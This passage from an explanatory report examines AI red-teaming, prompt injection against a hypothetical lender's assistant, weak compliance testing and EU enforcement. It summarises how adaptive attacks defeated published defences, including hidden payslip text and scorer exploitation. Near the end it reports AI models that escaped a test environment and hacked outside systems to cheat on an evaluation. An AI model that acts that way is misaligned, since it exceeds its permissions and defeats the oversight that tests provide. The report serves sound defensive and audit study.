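The other four defences did no better. RPO, a prompt tuned to block harmful requests, failed in 96% or 98% of cases, depending on the attack method. Circuit Breakers, a form of training against jailbreaks, failed every time. So did StruQ, which trains a model to resist instructions planted in its data. Data Sentinel checks whether incoming text stops a model from repeating a secret key, and its developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks. Nasr and colleagues got past the check in every case and made the target model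 do the attacker's task instead of the user's, with over 80% accuracy.

The results for a different base model, GPT-5 Mini, are the most worrying for anyone who relies on a static suite. The fixed attack never worked, with or without any of the seven add-on defences in the table. The adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time with no defence and between 47% and 81% of the time with one of the seven. A company that ran only the fixed attack would have seen perfect scores throughout and could not have told which of these defences was worth buying.

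The search also needed few attempts. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of attempts before the first success ranged from 13 to 46, leaving out the cases where it never succeeded. These medians are well below the 200 applications that the lender's fraud ring might submit. But the researchers' software had access to the agent's responses and, for the filters, a score for how likely the text was to be an attack. A fraudster would learn only whether the loan was approved, perhaps days later, so the ring would probably need more attempts.

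These percentages are also unreliable as forecasts because the researchers deliberately assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and the models date from 2025. They used different benchmarks for different defences, so the rates aren't a ranking of all 12. Fixed tests can also be too flattering if they ignore how much a defence interferes with ordinary use. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of the benchmark's ordinary tasks with no defence, but 39% with Protect AI's filter or PIGuard. The lender's suite should therefore contain plenty of honest payslips as well.

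Nasr and colleagues left out defences that make an agent decide on its actions before it reads any untrusted text. Attacks on these defences would have been certain to fail in most of the study's scenarios, but the defences suit only a limited range of tasks. The lender could use one to stop a payslip from making the assistant open another applicant's file. It would not protect the recommendation, which has to depend on what the payslip contains.

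### People, software and attacks that adapt

For the human part of the study, Nasr and colleagues ran an online contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants wrote text for an agent to read and watched what it did. They scored more for shorter attacks and did not know whether a defence was in place. At least one contestant beat each challenge.

The researchers compared people with the automated search on 29 scenarios that both had attempted. The search succeeded in 69% of them, with up to 800 attempts at each, while the contestants as a group succeeded in all 29. However, hundreds of contestants were competing against a single run of the search. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The group's perfect score may owe as much to the number and variety of attackers as to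 human ingenuity, and Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would improve the search's score.

Lempinen and colleagues tested adaptation more cleanly, because they kept nearly everything else the same. They ran their 25 conversations against all nine models in two versions. In the static version, the software sent prepared messages in order. In the adaptive version, a small language model could rewrite each message after the first, based on the target's last reply. The researchers then read the logs themselves and found that the static version had extracted harmful instructions in 19 of 225 conversations (8%) and the adaptive version in 108 (48%).

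A model far smaller than most of its targets wrote all the revised messages. Whether a test is automated is therefore a poor guide to its strength. A program that rewrites its failed attacks does much of what a human red team does, and a test run by hand is still static if the person only pastes prompts from a list. A buyer learns more by asking whether the attacks changed in response to the system's replies.

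People may still be better at inventing new kinds of attack. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategies among those their search produced, though language models have improved a great deal since. OpenAI still used human experts as well as automated search to test GPT-5.6.

The lender can afford adaptive software. A language model could revise each of the 20 payslip templates up to 800 times, for at most 16,000 attempts. At two cents each, these would cost €320, plus the cost of the model that writes the revisions. The testers could then use their 14 days on hidden instructions to look for ideas the software had missed.

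Automated scores still need a human check. In AVISE's static version, 44 of the 60 successes that the AI judge recorded were false alarms. By the judge's count, adapting the attacks raised the success rate only from about 27% to 50%, but the actual rise was from 8% to 48%. The paper's abstract gives the judge's accuracy on the adaptive version, which was 92%, but its accuracy on the static version was only 79%. For the model Qwen 3.5, the judge counted five successes in the static version and two in the adaptive one, while the researchers found one and three, so the automated result alone would wrongly suggest that adapting weakened the attack.

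An attacking model can exploit an automated scorer too. When Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ, their model earned a high score by repeating a phrase many times, which showed nothing useful about the defence. The researchers therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

### How a test becomes a formality

Suppose a vendor offers the lender an "AI red-teaming certificate" for €3,000. The vendor will run 5,000 public prompts overnight and send a 60-page report by morning. The lender's own testing plan is better but costs €48,000. The lender could choose the certificate because it is cheaper if it wants only proof of testing, the auditor checks only that a report exists, and nobody else can judge the report's quality. The payment card industry had a similar problem when suppliers sold scans as penetration tests. The evidence below comes mostly from ordinary security compliance, where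 the market for such reports is older.

Companies often want the certificate more than the findings. In the United States, many business customers ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, which gives an independent accountant's opinion on the supplier's controls over customer data. The Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (2026) reports that many companies seek one to satisfy a contract, and that a cheap report may do so despite obvious deficiencies. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) expect similar behaviour under the EU AI Act. They cite estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, which gives companies a reason to satisfy the letter of the law as cheaply as possible. Their examples involve escaping the Act's scope, claiming its exemptions or fitting into a less regulated category,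 not weak testing. They found little documented evidence of such behaviour so far.

There are exceptions. Sean Linton, an audit partner who chairs a working group on SOC 2 for the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), told the Journal of Accountancy that companies that care about security see findings as a chance to improve. The lender may be one of them, because it would bear the losses from bad loans, but it has less incentive to act on findings about leaks of applicants' payslips.

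The AICPA is also worried about auditors who do little more than confirm that the paperwork exists. Its ethics chief says in the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) that some firms rely too heavily on outside software platforms without applying their own judgment. The article warns of engagements that use identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for different clients. The platform may also control what the auditor sees. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC Engagements* (2026) advises accountants to examine contract terms that shift control, professional judgment or access to evidence to the tool provider. These articles don't establish how common the problem is, but the AICPA thought it serious enough to alert the people who review accounting firms' work.

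Poor quality is hard to see from outside, partly because "red teaming" has no fixed meaning. Feffer and colleagues found in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) that companies and researchers used the term for activities with different purposes, targets, methods and consequences. They argued that presenting it as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater". With usage this loose, the vendor could call its overnight run a red team. Even specialists can struggle to judge a single report, which is all the lender's customers and investors would see. The AICPA tells its reviewers that one SOC 2 file is often not enough, and that they may need to compare about five when they suspect a problem.

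The evidence that the cheapest report wins is weaker. Linton describes "intense fee pressures" on medium-sized accounting firms, and other accountants complain of vendors that promise results in weeks or even hours. These accountants compete with the cheap suppliers, and their complaints don't show how much of the market those suppliers have won. Still, if customers accept both reports, the lender has little commercial reason to pay €45,000 more.

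### The accusations against Delve

The most detailed recent accusation of empty compliance concerns Delve, an American start-up whose software helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar reviews. In March 2026, an anonymous former customer alleged in *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) that the company supplied made-up evidence and wrote auditors' conclusions in advance, and that auditors then signed them with little checking. Delve denies this. The case concerns conventional security controls, not AI testing, but it is relevant to every step in the argument above.

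DeepDelver admits that their own company, a Delve customer, adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because it wanted to finish quickly. Delve first quoted $15,000, then lowered its price to $6,000 after the company mentioned a competitor. According to DeepDelver, the lower price included a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the full $6,000 had gone to the penetration test, the rate would have been $30 an hour, compared with about €150 for the lender's testers. DeepDelver says the test never happened, because Delve told the company that a vulnerability scan was enough.

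The allegation about auditors rests mainly on leaked reports. DeepDelver searched 494 SOC 2 reports and found the same sentence about security software in 493 of them. Corporate Compliance Insights described 493 reports as nearly identical, which is more than that search alone can show. The 259 reports that covered a period of operation all contained the same conclusion, with the same missing word, that nobody could test the incident controls because there had been no incidents. All 259 also recorded no significant changes in key staff roles.

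Delve replied in *Response to Misleading Claims* that it does not issue reports. It said that it gives customers a draft, and that independent, licensed auditors then test the controls and write the final opinion. It also said that shared wording is normal because companies adopt standard controls, and that its pre-filled documents are only starting points.

This is a reasonable answer to the finding about one repeated sentence. It is less convincing about the test conclusions, because hundreds of different companies would not normally produce identical results. But Delve described the leaked documents as drafts, and identical drafts would matter much less if auditors later replaced the conclusions with their own. DeepDelver says the auditors did not. Settling this would require comparing the drafts with the final reports and the auditors' working papers.

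Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, later conceded more in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, writing that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He said Delve was removing some audit firms from its network, halting any automation that interacted with audits, and offering customers free re-audits and penetration tests. He also said the evidence pointed to a malicious attacker who had bought Delve's service under false pretences and stolen its data. Neither reply directly addresses the claim that a scan replaced the penetration test. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reported that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator had quietly dropped Delve from its directory.

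How the source got the documents doesn't settle whether their contents are genuine. Still, the writer is anonymous and hostile to the company, so the account is best treated as a detailed allegation.

The story also shows that a cheap report can lose a company money if even a few customers read it. DeepDelver says that many large customers never opened the company's report, but others asked to see the penetration test and the latest risk assessment. The company could not produce an honest answer in time and lost several deals. The lender's customers are loan applicants, who will never ask for such a report, so any pressure on the lender would have to come from its investors, auditors or a regulator.

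### The case for cheap tests

If every company had to pay for something like the lender's 40-day plan, many small ones would do nothing. Sellers of SOC 2 software similarly argue that their tools make the reports more accessible and efficient. Even their critics in the accounting profession agree that collecting evidence automatically is better than having clients submit dozens of screenshots. A five-person company that runs garak every week will know more about its chatbot than one that is saving up for a red team.

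Frequent tests also find some faults sooner. Suppose a change to the lender's filters lets half of all doctored payslips through. With ten attacks a month and loans of €10,000, the lender could lose up to €50,000 a month. If it tests once a year and the change could happen at any time, finding the fault will take six months on average and could cost up to €300,000. A €30 suite run after each change could find it the same day.

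That works only if the suite contains the right kind of attack. If it covers a third of the possible faults, it will save an average of up to €100,000 per fault, which is still an excellent return on €30. Running the same suite more often won't catch the other two thirds, because it will miss the same attacks every time. People or adaptive software have to find those attacks, and the lender can then add them to the suite. The EU's Code of Practice similarly allows light automated checks between full evaluations, but not in place of them.

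Cheap tests do the most harm when someone sells or accepts them as something else. If the €3,000 report were called "an automated scan with public prompts", the lender could buy it knowing what it was getting. But if a customer reads "red team" on the cover and stops asking questions, the lender might have been better off without a certificate.

### Signs of an empty test

A reader who can't repeat a test can still look for signs in the report that nobody tested much:

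- The report could describe any company. A report on a lender's assistant that covers bombs and drugs but never mentions payslips probably came from a general library.
- It does not identify the version of the model, the assistant's instructions or the filters that were active, so nobody can tell whether the results still apply.
- Every attack came from a fixed list, and the logs contain no second attempt that builds on a failed first one.
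- It gives a success rate without the number of attempts, the number of repeats or a definition of success.
- An AI judge scored the replies, and there is no sign that a person checked any of its decisions.
- It has a polished summary and a list of remedies but no transcripts. Language models can write both in seconds.
- The results, sample sizes or spelling mistakes match those in a report for another client. Shared descriptions of method are normal, but shared findings are not.
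- The conclusion is older than the evidence, or the vendor had a draft opinion ready before it received a description of the system.
- The testers found nothing, even with the filters off, and did not investigate why.
- The price and the dates don't fit the work. Two hundred hours of expert testing can't cost a few thousand euros or finish overnight.
- There is no account of what the testers tried without success or had no time to try.

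Most of these signs have innocent explanations. A vendor may withhold transcripts because they contain working attacks, but should then be willing to show them in person. A well-defended system can pass a genuine test. Conclusions that predate the evidence and identical findings for different clients are much harder to explain away.

The lender can also test the vendor by planting a weakness in the copy of its system before the work starts. For example, it could make the assistant obey any instruction in a payslip's footer. A competent tester who reads the documents and tries to exploit them should find the weakness within a day or two, but a vendor that only sends its 5,000 public prompts through the chat window will miss it.

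## How auditors and certifiers judge a test

Unlike the lender, its investors can't test a vendor by planting a weakness. They see only documents, and many will rely on an auditor to judge whether those documents are credible. Auditors provide assurance, which is an independent party's conclusion, at a stated level of confidence, that something meets given criteria. For adversarial testing, auditors most often lack the criteria.

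### From criteria to a conclusion

Auditors start with criteria, which must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable under ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work outside financial accounts. "The assistant is secure" would not qualify, because two competent auditors could read the same logs and disagree. "At most one in 200 doctored payslips leads the assistant to make a recommendation that the applicant's finances don't justify" would be much better if it also specified how skilled the attackers must be.

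The auditor then gathers evidence, the weakest of which comes from reading the testers' report. The auditor learns more by questioning the testers, recounting the successes from the raw logs, or rerunning a saved attack. For the most capable models, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between "confirmation" and "robustness" assessments. A confirmation assessment examines how the developer ran its own tests and whether its conclusions follow, sometimes by replicating the tests, while a robustness assessment applies independent methods. An outsider who only does a confirmation assessment can catch a miscount but may never try an attack that the developer overlooked.

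Auditors usually check a sample of the test records. Suppose the testers logged 600 attempts and misreported 5% of them. An auditor who rereads 25 records chosen at random has about a 73% chance of finding at least one error, and rereading 60 raises the chance to about 96%. This check gives evidence about the log's accuracy but none about attacks the testers never tried.

An auditor's conclusion gives either reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to give a positive opinion that the assistant met the criteria, with a high level of confidence but no guarantee. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, often mainly interviews and comparisons, and concludes only that they found nothing to suggest that the assistant fell short. That conclusion can be true even if the auditor did very little work, so a reader of a limited assurance report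 should check its summary of the work.

If nobody has set a pass mark, the auditor can't conclude that the assistant resists attack, but can still check whether the lender has a testing policy, followed it and kept records. The criterion then becomes "the lender carries out adversarial testing". An auditor can give reasonable assurance of that even if the testing was weak, because the level of assurance describes how sure the auditor is that a claim is true, and a claim that demands little is easier to verify.

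Instructions to auditors often don't ask them to judge whether a test was good enough. The Cloud Security Alliance is an industry body that publishes security controls for AI. Its *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* tells auditors to determine whether technical audits such as red teaming are "formalized". The Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* is somewhat more demanding because auditors must also verify results, including those of security tests, but verifying a result is different from judging whether it is good enough.

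One remedy is to have someone challenge the criteria before the test. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) recommended this in a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. For important uses of AI, AIUC wants a team separate from the developers to question the test plan and thresholds, among other things. The lender could do this in an afternoon by asking its head of fraud why the limit is one in 200 and not one in 2,000.

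### What each scheme accepts as proof

ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures it uses to run its AI work. The nearest control to adversarial testing, A.6.2.4, requires the organisation to "define and document verification and validation measures for the AI system" and to specify criteria for their use. That requirement doesn't mention attackers. An organisation can also leave out a control from Annex A if it justifies the omission.

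A certifier checks whether the lender planned, ran and recorded its tests, and does not have to rerun any attack. ISO published the rules for these certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, in July 2025 (ISO, 2025). The final draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) requires the certifier to define what its audit team must know about the client's technical area, such as natural language processing or fraud detection. Several people can supply that knowledge between them. The draft bases the length of an audit partly on how many people work on the client's AI. That number is a fair measure of how much management there is to inspect, but a small team can build an assistant that can be attacked by many routes.

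The draft also explains that a 42001 certificate can be used in a separate scheme for certifying products. A lender that wanted to certify the assistant itself would need such a scheme.

SOC 2 reports give reasonable assurance about a company's controls, but the company largely chooses and describes those controls itself. One of the general criteria requires "ongoing and/or separate evaluations" of whether controls work, and its guidance lists penetration testing as an example. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period. If the lender lists an annual red-team test as a control, the accountant will ask for the test report and perhaps for proof that the lender fixed what the testers found, but does not have to run any attacks.

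In a master's thesis, *AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, Jannawar (2026) goes further and writes that SOC 2 and the security standard ISO 27001 provide "no coverage" for prompt injection. This claim is slightly too strong, because a company that recognises prompt injection as a risk can include controls against it, which the accountant will examine. But a company that has never thought about hidden text in payslips could get a clean report without anyone raising the issue.

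AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1, is the most demanding of the schemes on this point. It applies to AI agents, which are systems that act with some independence. In the wording of the testing company LatticeFlow AI, control B001 requires an adversarial testing programme "conducted by qualified third parties to validate AI system resilience against adversarial inputs". The tests must follow a recognised classification of threats. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author belongs to the standard's consortium, describes third-party tests every quarter and a new certificate every year.

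AIUC-1 splits the work between an audit and a technical test. BSI, the British standards company, audits governance, policies, processes and operational controls. The accounting firm Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation as an AIUC-1 auditor, says the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs, and the agent is then tested with "thousands of adversarial prompts" before it gets a certificate. Certification therefore includes new attacks on the agent, which is more than ISO/IEC 42001 or SOC 2 requires. But the prompts could all come from a fixed list, and the number of prompts is not a pass mark. A buyer should ask to see the attack results as well as the certificate.

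The AIUC-1 scheme is spreading. In October 2026, the AICPA announced a joint certification with AIUC. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported that they described it as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. It combines SOC 2 and AIUC-1, according to *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026). A month later, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported that BlackLine, an accounting software company, said it was the first platform of its type to earn AIUC-1 certification. A certificate for another company's finance agent is not evidence about the lender's agent, even if both run on the same model.

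Singapore has experimented with testing instead of certifying. In 2025 its AI Verify Foundation ran a Global AI Assurance Pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The testers examined real applications and worked out with each organisation which risks to measure. A continuing sandbox followed in July 2025. The pilot produced useful lessons about method, such as the need for care with AI judges. It set no pass mark and issued no certificate, so the lender would have gained a proper test but no formal proof of passing to show its investors.

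| Scheme | What it covers | Proof of adversarial testing | Does anyone launch new attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management system | Documented measures and criteria | Not required |
| SOC 2 | Controls that the company describes | Test report and repair records, if testing is a listed control | Not required |
| AIUC-1 | One AI agent and the controls around it | Third-party tests, plus an audit of controls | Yes, in the technical test |
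| Singapore's pilot | One application | The specialist's own results | Yes, if the parties choose that risk |

### What happened when New York required audits

No law has yet produced a large public record of adversarial tests, but New York City's Local Law 144 requires another kind of evaluation, a bias audit, for software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring and promotion. An employer that uses such software must commission an independent audit every year, post a summary and notify candidates. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*.

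The city's law requires the auditor to divide the rate at which the tool selects each group by the rate for the most selected group. If a tool picks 40% of women and 50% of men, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.8. As a rule of thumb, American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 complies as long as it posts the figure.

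*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules let the auditor or a standards body decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The employer decides whether its tool falls under the law, so two employers with identical software can reach different answers if one gives the software's score less weight.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates in October and November 2023. Most of the employers had hired Cornell University graduates. The students searched as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and invited the employers to correct mistakes. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had posted both.

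These figures do not mean that 95% of employers broke the law. Some used no such software, some had decided the law didn't apply to them, and some may have hidden the report too well for a student to find. Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law did not apply. Wright and colleagues call the situation "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation. The sample also over-represents employers of graduates and dates from the law's first months.

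The results employers posted were suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. In a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two areas before the study began. Employers also omitted a fifth of the ratios because the groups were too small, which the rules allow. Employers suppressing bad results would explain all this better than almost every tool in the sample being fair, though the evidence doesn't prove it.

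The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed how New York City enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises them. The city agency had checked the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors checked the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations. They also found that 75% of their test calls to the city's complaints line never reached the right agency, which helps explain why the agency had so few complaints to investigate.

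Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from lists of employers already known to have posted audits. The sample was therefore not random, and the companies in it had at least tried to comply. The 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the posting. These violations are unconfirmed, and some companies may account for several.

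The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to investigate all the potential violations the state had found. Like many people who write about the law, Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that sells these audits, but the numbers come from the Comptroller. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) told clients in November to expect more aggressive enforcement from the agency generally, under a new commissioner with more money and staff.

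A bias audit is a calculation on past data, while an adversarial test is an attack, so the comparison is imperfect. If anything, it understates how hard adversarial testing is to judge. New York defined its audit formula precisely enough for Galdon Clavell and González Sendino to build software that applies it (*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, 2025). Even so, employers controlled the scope, and city inspectors missed most of what state auditors found in the same documents. A law that required "an independent adversarial test" without specifying the method would leave both employers and inspectors more room for error.

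### Who pays, who picks the tester and who may publish

The company pays for its own audit in nearly all of these schemes, as merchants do under the card standard. The best evidence on whether this matters comes from a field experiment that Duflo and colleagues published in 2013. It took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their environmental auditors. Those auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. In the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. Auditors in this group reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution.

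The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of payment. Smoke is also easier to remeasure than resistance to attack. But AI tests can be rechecked too, because testers can save their attacks. An auditor who knows that someone may rerun a sample of them has good reason to be careful.

AI schemes instead mostly restrict what else certifiers can sell to their clients. ISO/IEC's draft bars certifiers from advising their certification clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also bars them from carrying out a client's internal audits, even if they call the work an "inspection". These rules stop a certifier from approving its own advice, but a client that dislikes a strict certifier can still choose another one next time. AIUC has a different mix of interests because it wrote its standard and also arranges insurance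 for AI agents. An insurer loses money when a certified agent fails, which is a useful incentive, but it also gains business when the standard is widely adopted.

The choice of tester can matter as much as the choice of auditor. If the lender picks a weak red team, even an honest auditor will confirm a weak test. The lender could ask its auditor to approve the testers beforehand, or let the auditor choose from three candidates.

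New York's law seems to have failed most clearly on publication, because it left employers to post the results. SOC 2 reports normally go only to customers and others who need them. ISO certificates are public, but the audit reports behind them usually aren't. There are good reasons not to publish working attacks, so a sensible compromise would let the lender's testers send their full report straight to the auditor, and let the auditor publish the scope, the dates and the number of unresolved findings. The EU's Code of Practice gives outside evaluators a stronger position by limiting how long developers can delay publication of the evaluators' findings.

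In an article about a White House deal on AI, Desai (2026, *Schellman CEO*) asks who audits the AI auditors. The question is fair, though her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from a rule that required it.

The British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) included plans for a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework for assurers and an £11 million innovation fund, but no compulsory licence. The government counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, of which independent firms made up a relatively small part. It valued the market at £1.01 billion in 2024 and thought the figure could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035. That forecast depends on removing barriers to AI adoption, so it is better read as an ambition than a prediction. The official website now labels the roadmap as the work of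 a government that left office in 2026.

### Two files for the lender's assistant

Suppose an auditor receives two files about the assistant.

File A is 12 pages long. One night in March, a vendor sent the assistant 1,000 prompts and documents from a fixed library. A language model judged that the assistant had withstood 990 of them, and the cover shows a 99% pass rate.

File B is much longer and starts with the lender's threat model. Before the test, the lender wrote down two limits that had to hold after repairs. At most one doctored payslip in 200 could get an unjustified recommendation, and no applicant could access another's file. Two testers then followed the 40-day plan, using software to revise attacks that failed. They got recommendations by putting faint text in photographed payslips, and one payslip made the assistant open another applicant's file. They also sent 30 doctored applications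 to loan officers, who approved eight because the assistant's summary repeated an invented confirmation of income.

The lender improved the filter, removed the assistant's access to other files and made the summary mark unverified claims. The testers then repeated their saved attacks and uploaded 600 new payslips built from 200 templates, but none of the attacks succeeded.

The auditor asks the same ten questions about both files. One question, about what the testers left out, follows OWASP's *AI security testing*, which recommends setting minimum coverage beforehand and reporting untested threats as findings.

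| Question | File A | File B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Which harm and which attacker did the testers have in mind? | None named; mostly general prompts about weapons and drugs | Bad loans and leaked payslips; four attackers, including the fraud ring |
| 2. Who set the pass mark, and when? | Nobody before the run | The lender, in writing, before the test; no outsider challenged it |
| 3. What exactly did they attack? | Chat window and uploads; no model version or filter settings | Named versions, filters, permissions and loan officers |
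| 4. Who chose and paid the testers? | The lender | The lender |
| 5. How much time and access did they have? | One night; an applicant's view | 40 tester-days; full information; filters off for part of the test |
| 6. Did they revise attacks that failed? | No | Yes, by hand and with software |
| 7. Who scored the replies? | A language model, unchecked | Software counted recommendations; people read the summaries |
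| 8. What failed, and did the repairs hold? | Ten attempts, with no details and no repairs | Three weaknesses; two repairs held, and nobody retested the loan officers |
| 9. What did they leave untested? | No list | Poisoned training data; only two days on dishonest employees |
| 10. Can an auditor repeat the test? | Only if the vendor releases its prompts | Yes, from saved attacks and settings, but nobody outside has done so |

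The ten failures are the most useful evidence in file A, and nobody followed them up. If only 50 of the 1,000 items were doctored payslips and all ten failures were among them, the assistant would have failed 20% of the tests that matter most to the lender, even though the 99% overall pass rate would still be correct. The auditor could give reasonable assurance that the vendor ran a fixed set of prompts on one night in March, but could not properly draw any conclusion about how the assistant would handle fraudsters.

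File B is far better, but it does not support the lender's first limit of 0.5%. At the correlation of 0.5 assumed earlier, its 600 failed attacks support an upper bound of about 1%. On the same assumption, the lender would need about 1,200 failed attacks from 400 templates to support the 0.5% limit. The auditor should therefore decline to confirm that limit, however carefully the testers worked.

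The second limit is easier to confirm. Since the assistant no longer has permission to open other applicants' files, the auditor can try to open one directly and check the access settings. If that attempt also fails, the auditor can reasonably conclude that the limit works in the version tested. The auditor cannot conclude that the new summaries help loan officers, because the lender skipped that part of the retest. Testing the summaries on another 30 applications would take a few days and might show that officers in a hurry ignore the warning.

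A certifier working to ISO/IEC 42001 might accept either file as documented testing, but would probably comment on the criteria missing from file A. Under AIUC-1, neither file would replace the scheme's own technical test. An investor who saw only the certificate could not tell which file the lender had produced, so the investor should ask for at least the answers to questions 6 and 8. A vendor that ran one static test overnight will have very little to write in answer to either question.

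## How regulators and courts decide what was enough

Investors can only ask a company for the logs behind a red-team report, but since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to compel developers of general-purpose models to hand them over. It can also test the models itself. It has not yet announced whether it considers any developer's adversarial testing adequate. Courts have far more experience with open-ended duties. American judges have been deciding for almost a century whether companies took enough care when no statute specified the amount, though the leading cases are about barges and stolen data rather than AI.

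### The Commission's powers over developers

The AI Office can start by demanding documents and information under Article 91 of the AI Act. It can evaluate the model itself if these aren't enough to judge whether the developer complied, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 92*). Under Article 93, the Commission can request corrections, including withdrawal of the model from the market. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million, and notes that refusing a request for information is punishable on its own.

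If a developer ran weak tests, the AI Office's power to evaluate the model matters most, because the office could find attacks that the developer missed. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission request access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers the model learned in training) and the infrastructure that hosts it, including everything the developer's own employees can reach. The developer may not impose constraints that would materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do, because the developer could otherwise see which attacks they tried and block only those.

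These access rules are much firmer than those in the Code of Practice, which give outside evaluators "adequate" access. But the regulation doesn't set a length for the evaluation, a number of attempts or a result that would prove a breach. The Commission decides what access it needs based on the purpose of each evaluation.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert has had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, which is probably necessary because few people know how to attack the most capable models and many of them have worked for the companies that make them. The developer can object to an expert but can't choose one, which removes the main conflict of interest in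 private audits.

Before the Commission fines a developer, it must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. In urgent cases, if there appears at first sight to be a breach, it can act before opening proceedings and even keep a model off the market. It normally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The five years restart whenever the Commission takes a step such as requesting documents, up to a normal limit of ten years. A developer would therefore be wise to keep its attack logs for ten years, even if it retires the model sooner.

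None of these powers applies to the hypothetical lender, because it develops no general-purpose model. A national authority will enforce the high-risk rules against it once they apply in December 2027. Only eight member states had named their contact point for market surveillance by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

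### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. His firm represents developers in the EU, so he saw the process from their side.

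Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described some of the Commission's questions to AI developers in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It asked how they prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of their models after release. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to reply.

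The question about outside evaluators comes closest to adversarial testing. But none of the topics Virkkunen described concerns how long a red team worked, how many attacks it tried or why it stopped. A developer could describe its evaluators' access fully and truthfully even if they had only two days to use it.

The requests that followed in October concerned two incidents from the summer. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the models did this to cheat on the evaluation they were taking. Anthropic said that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it judged them insufficient,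 according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The European Commission records that the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control and model monitoring.

By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

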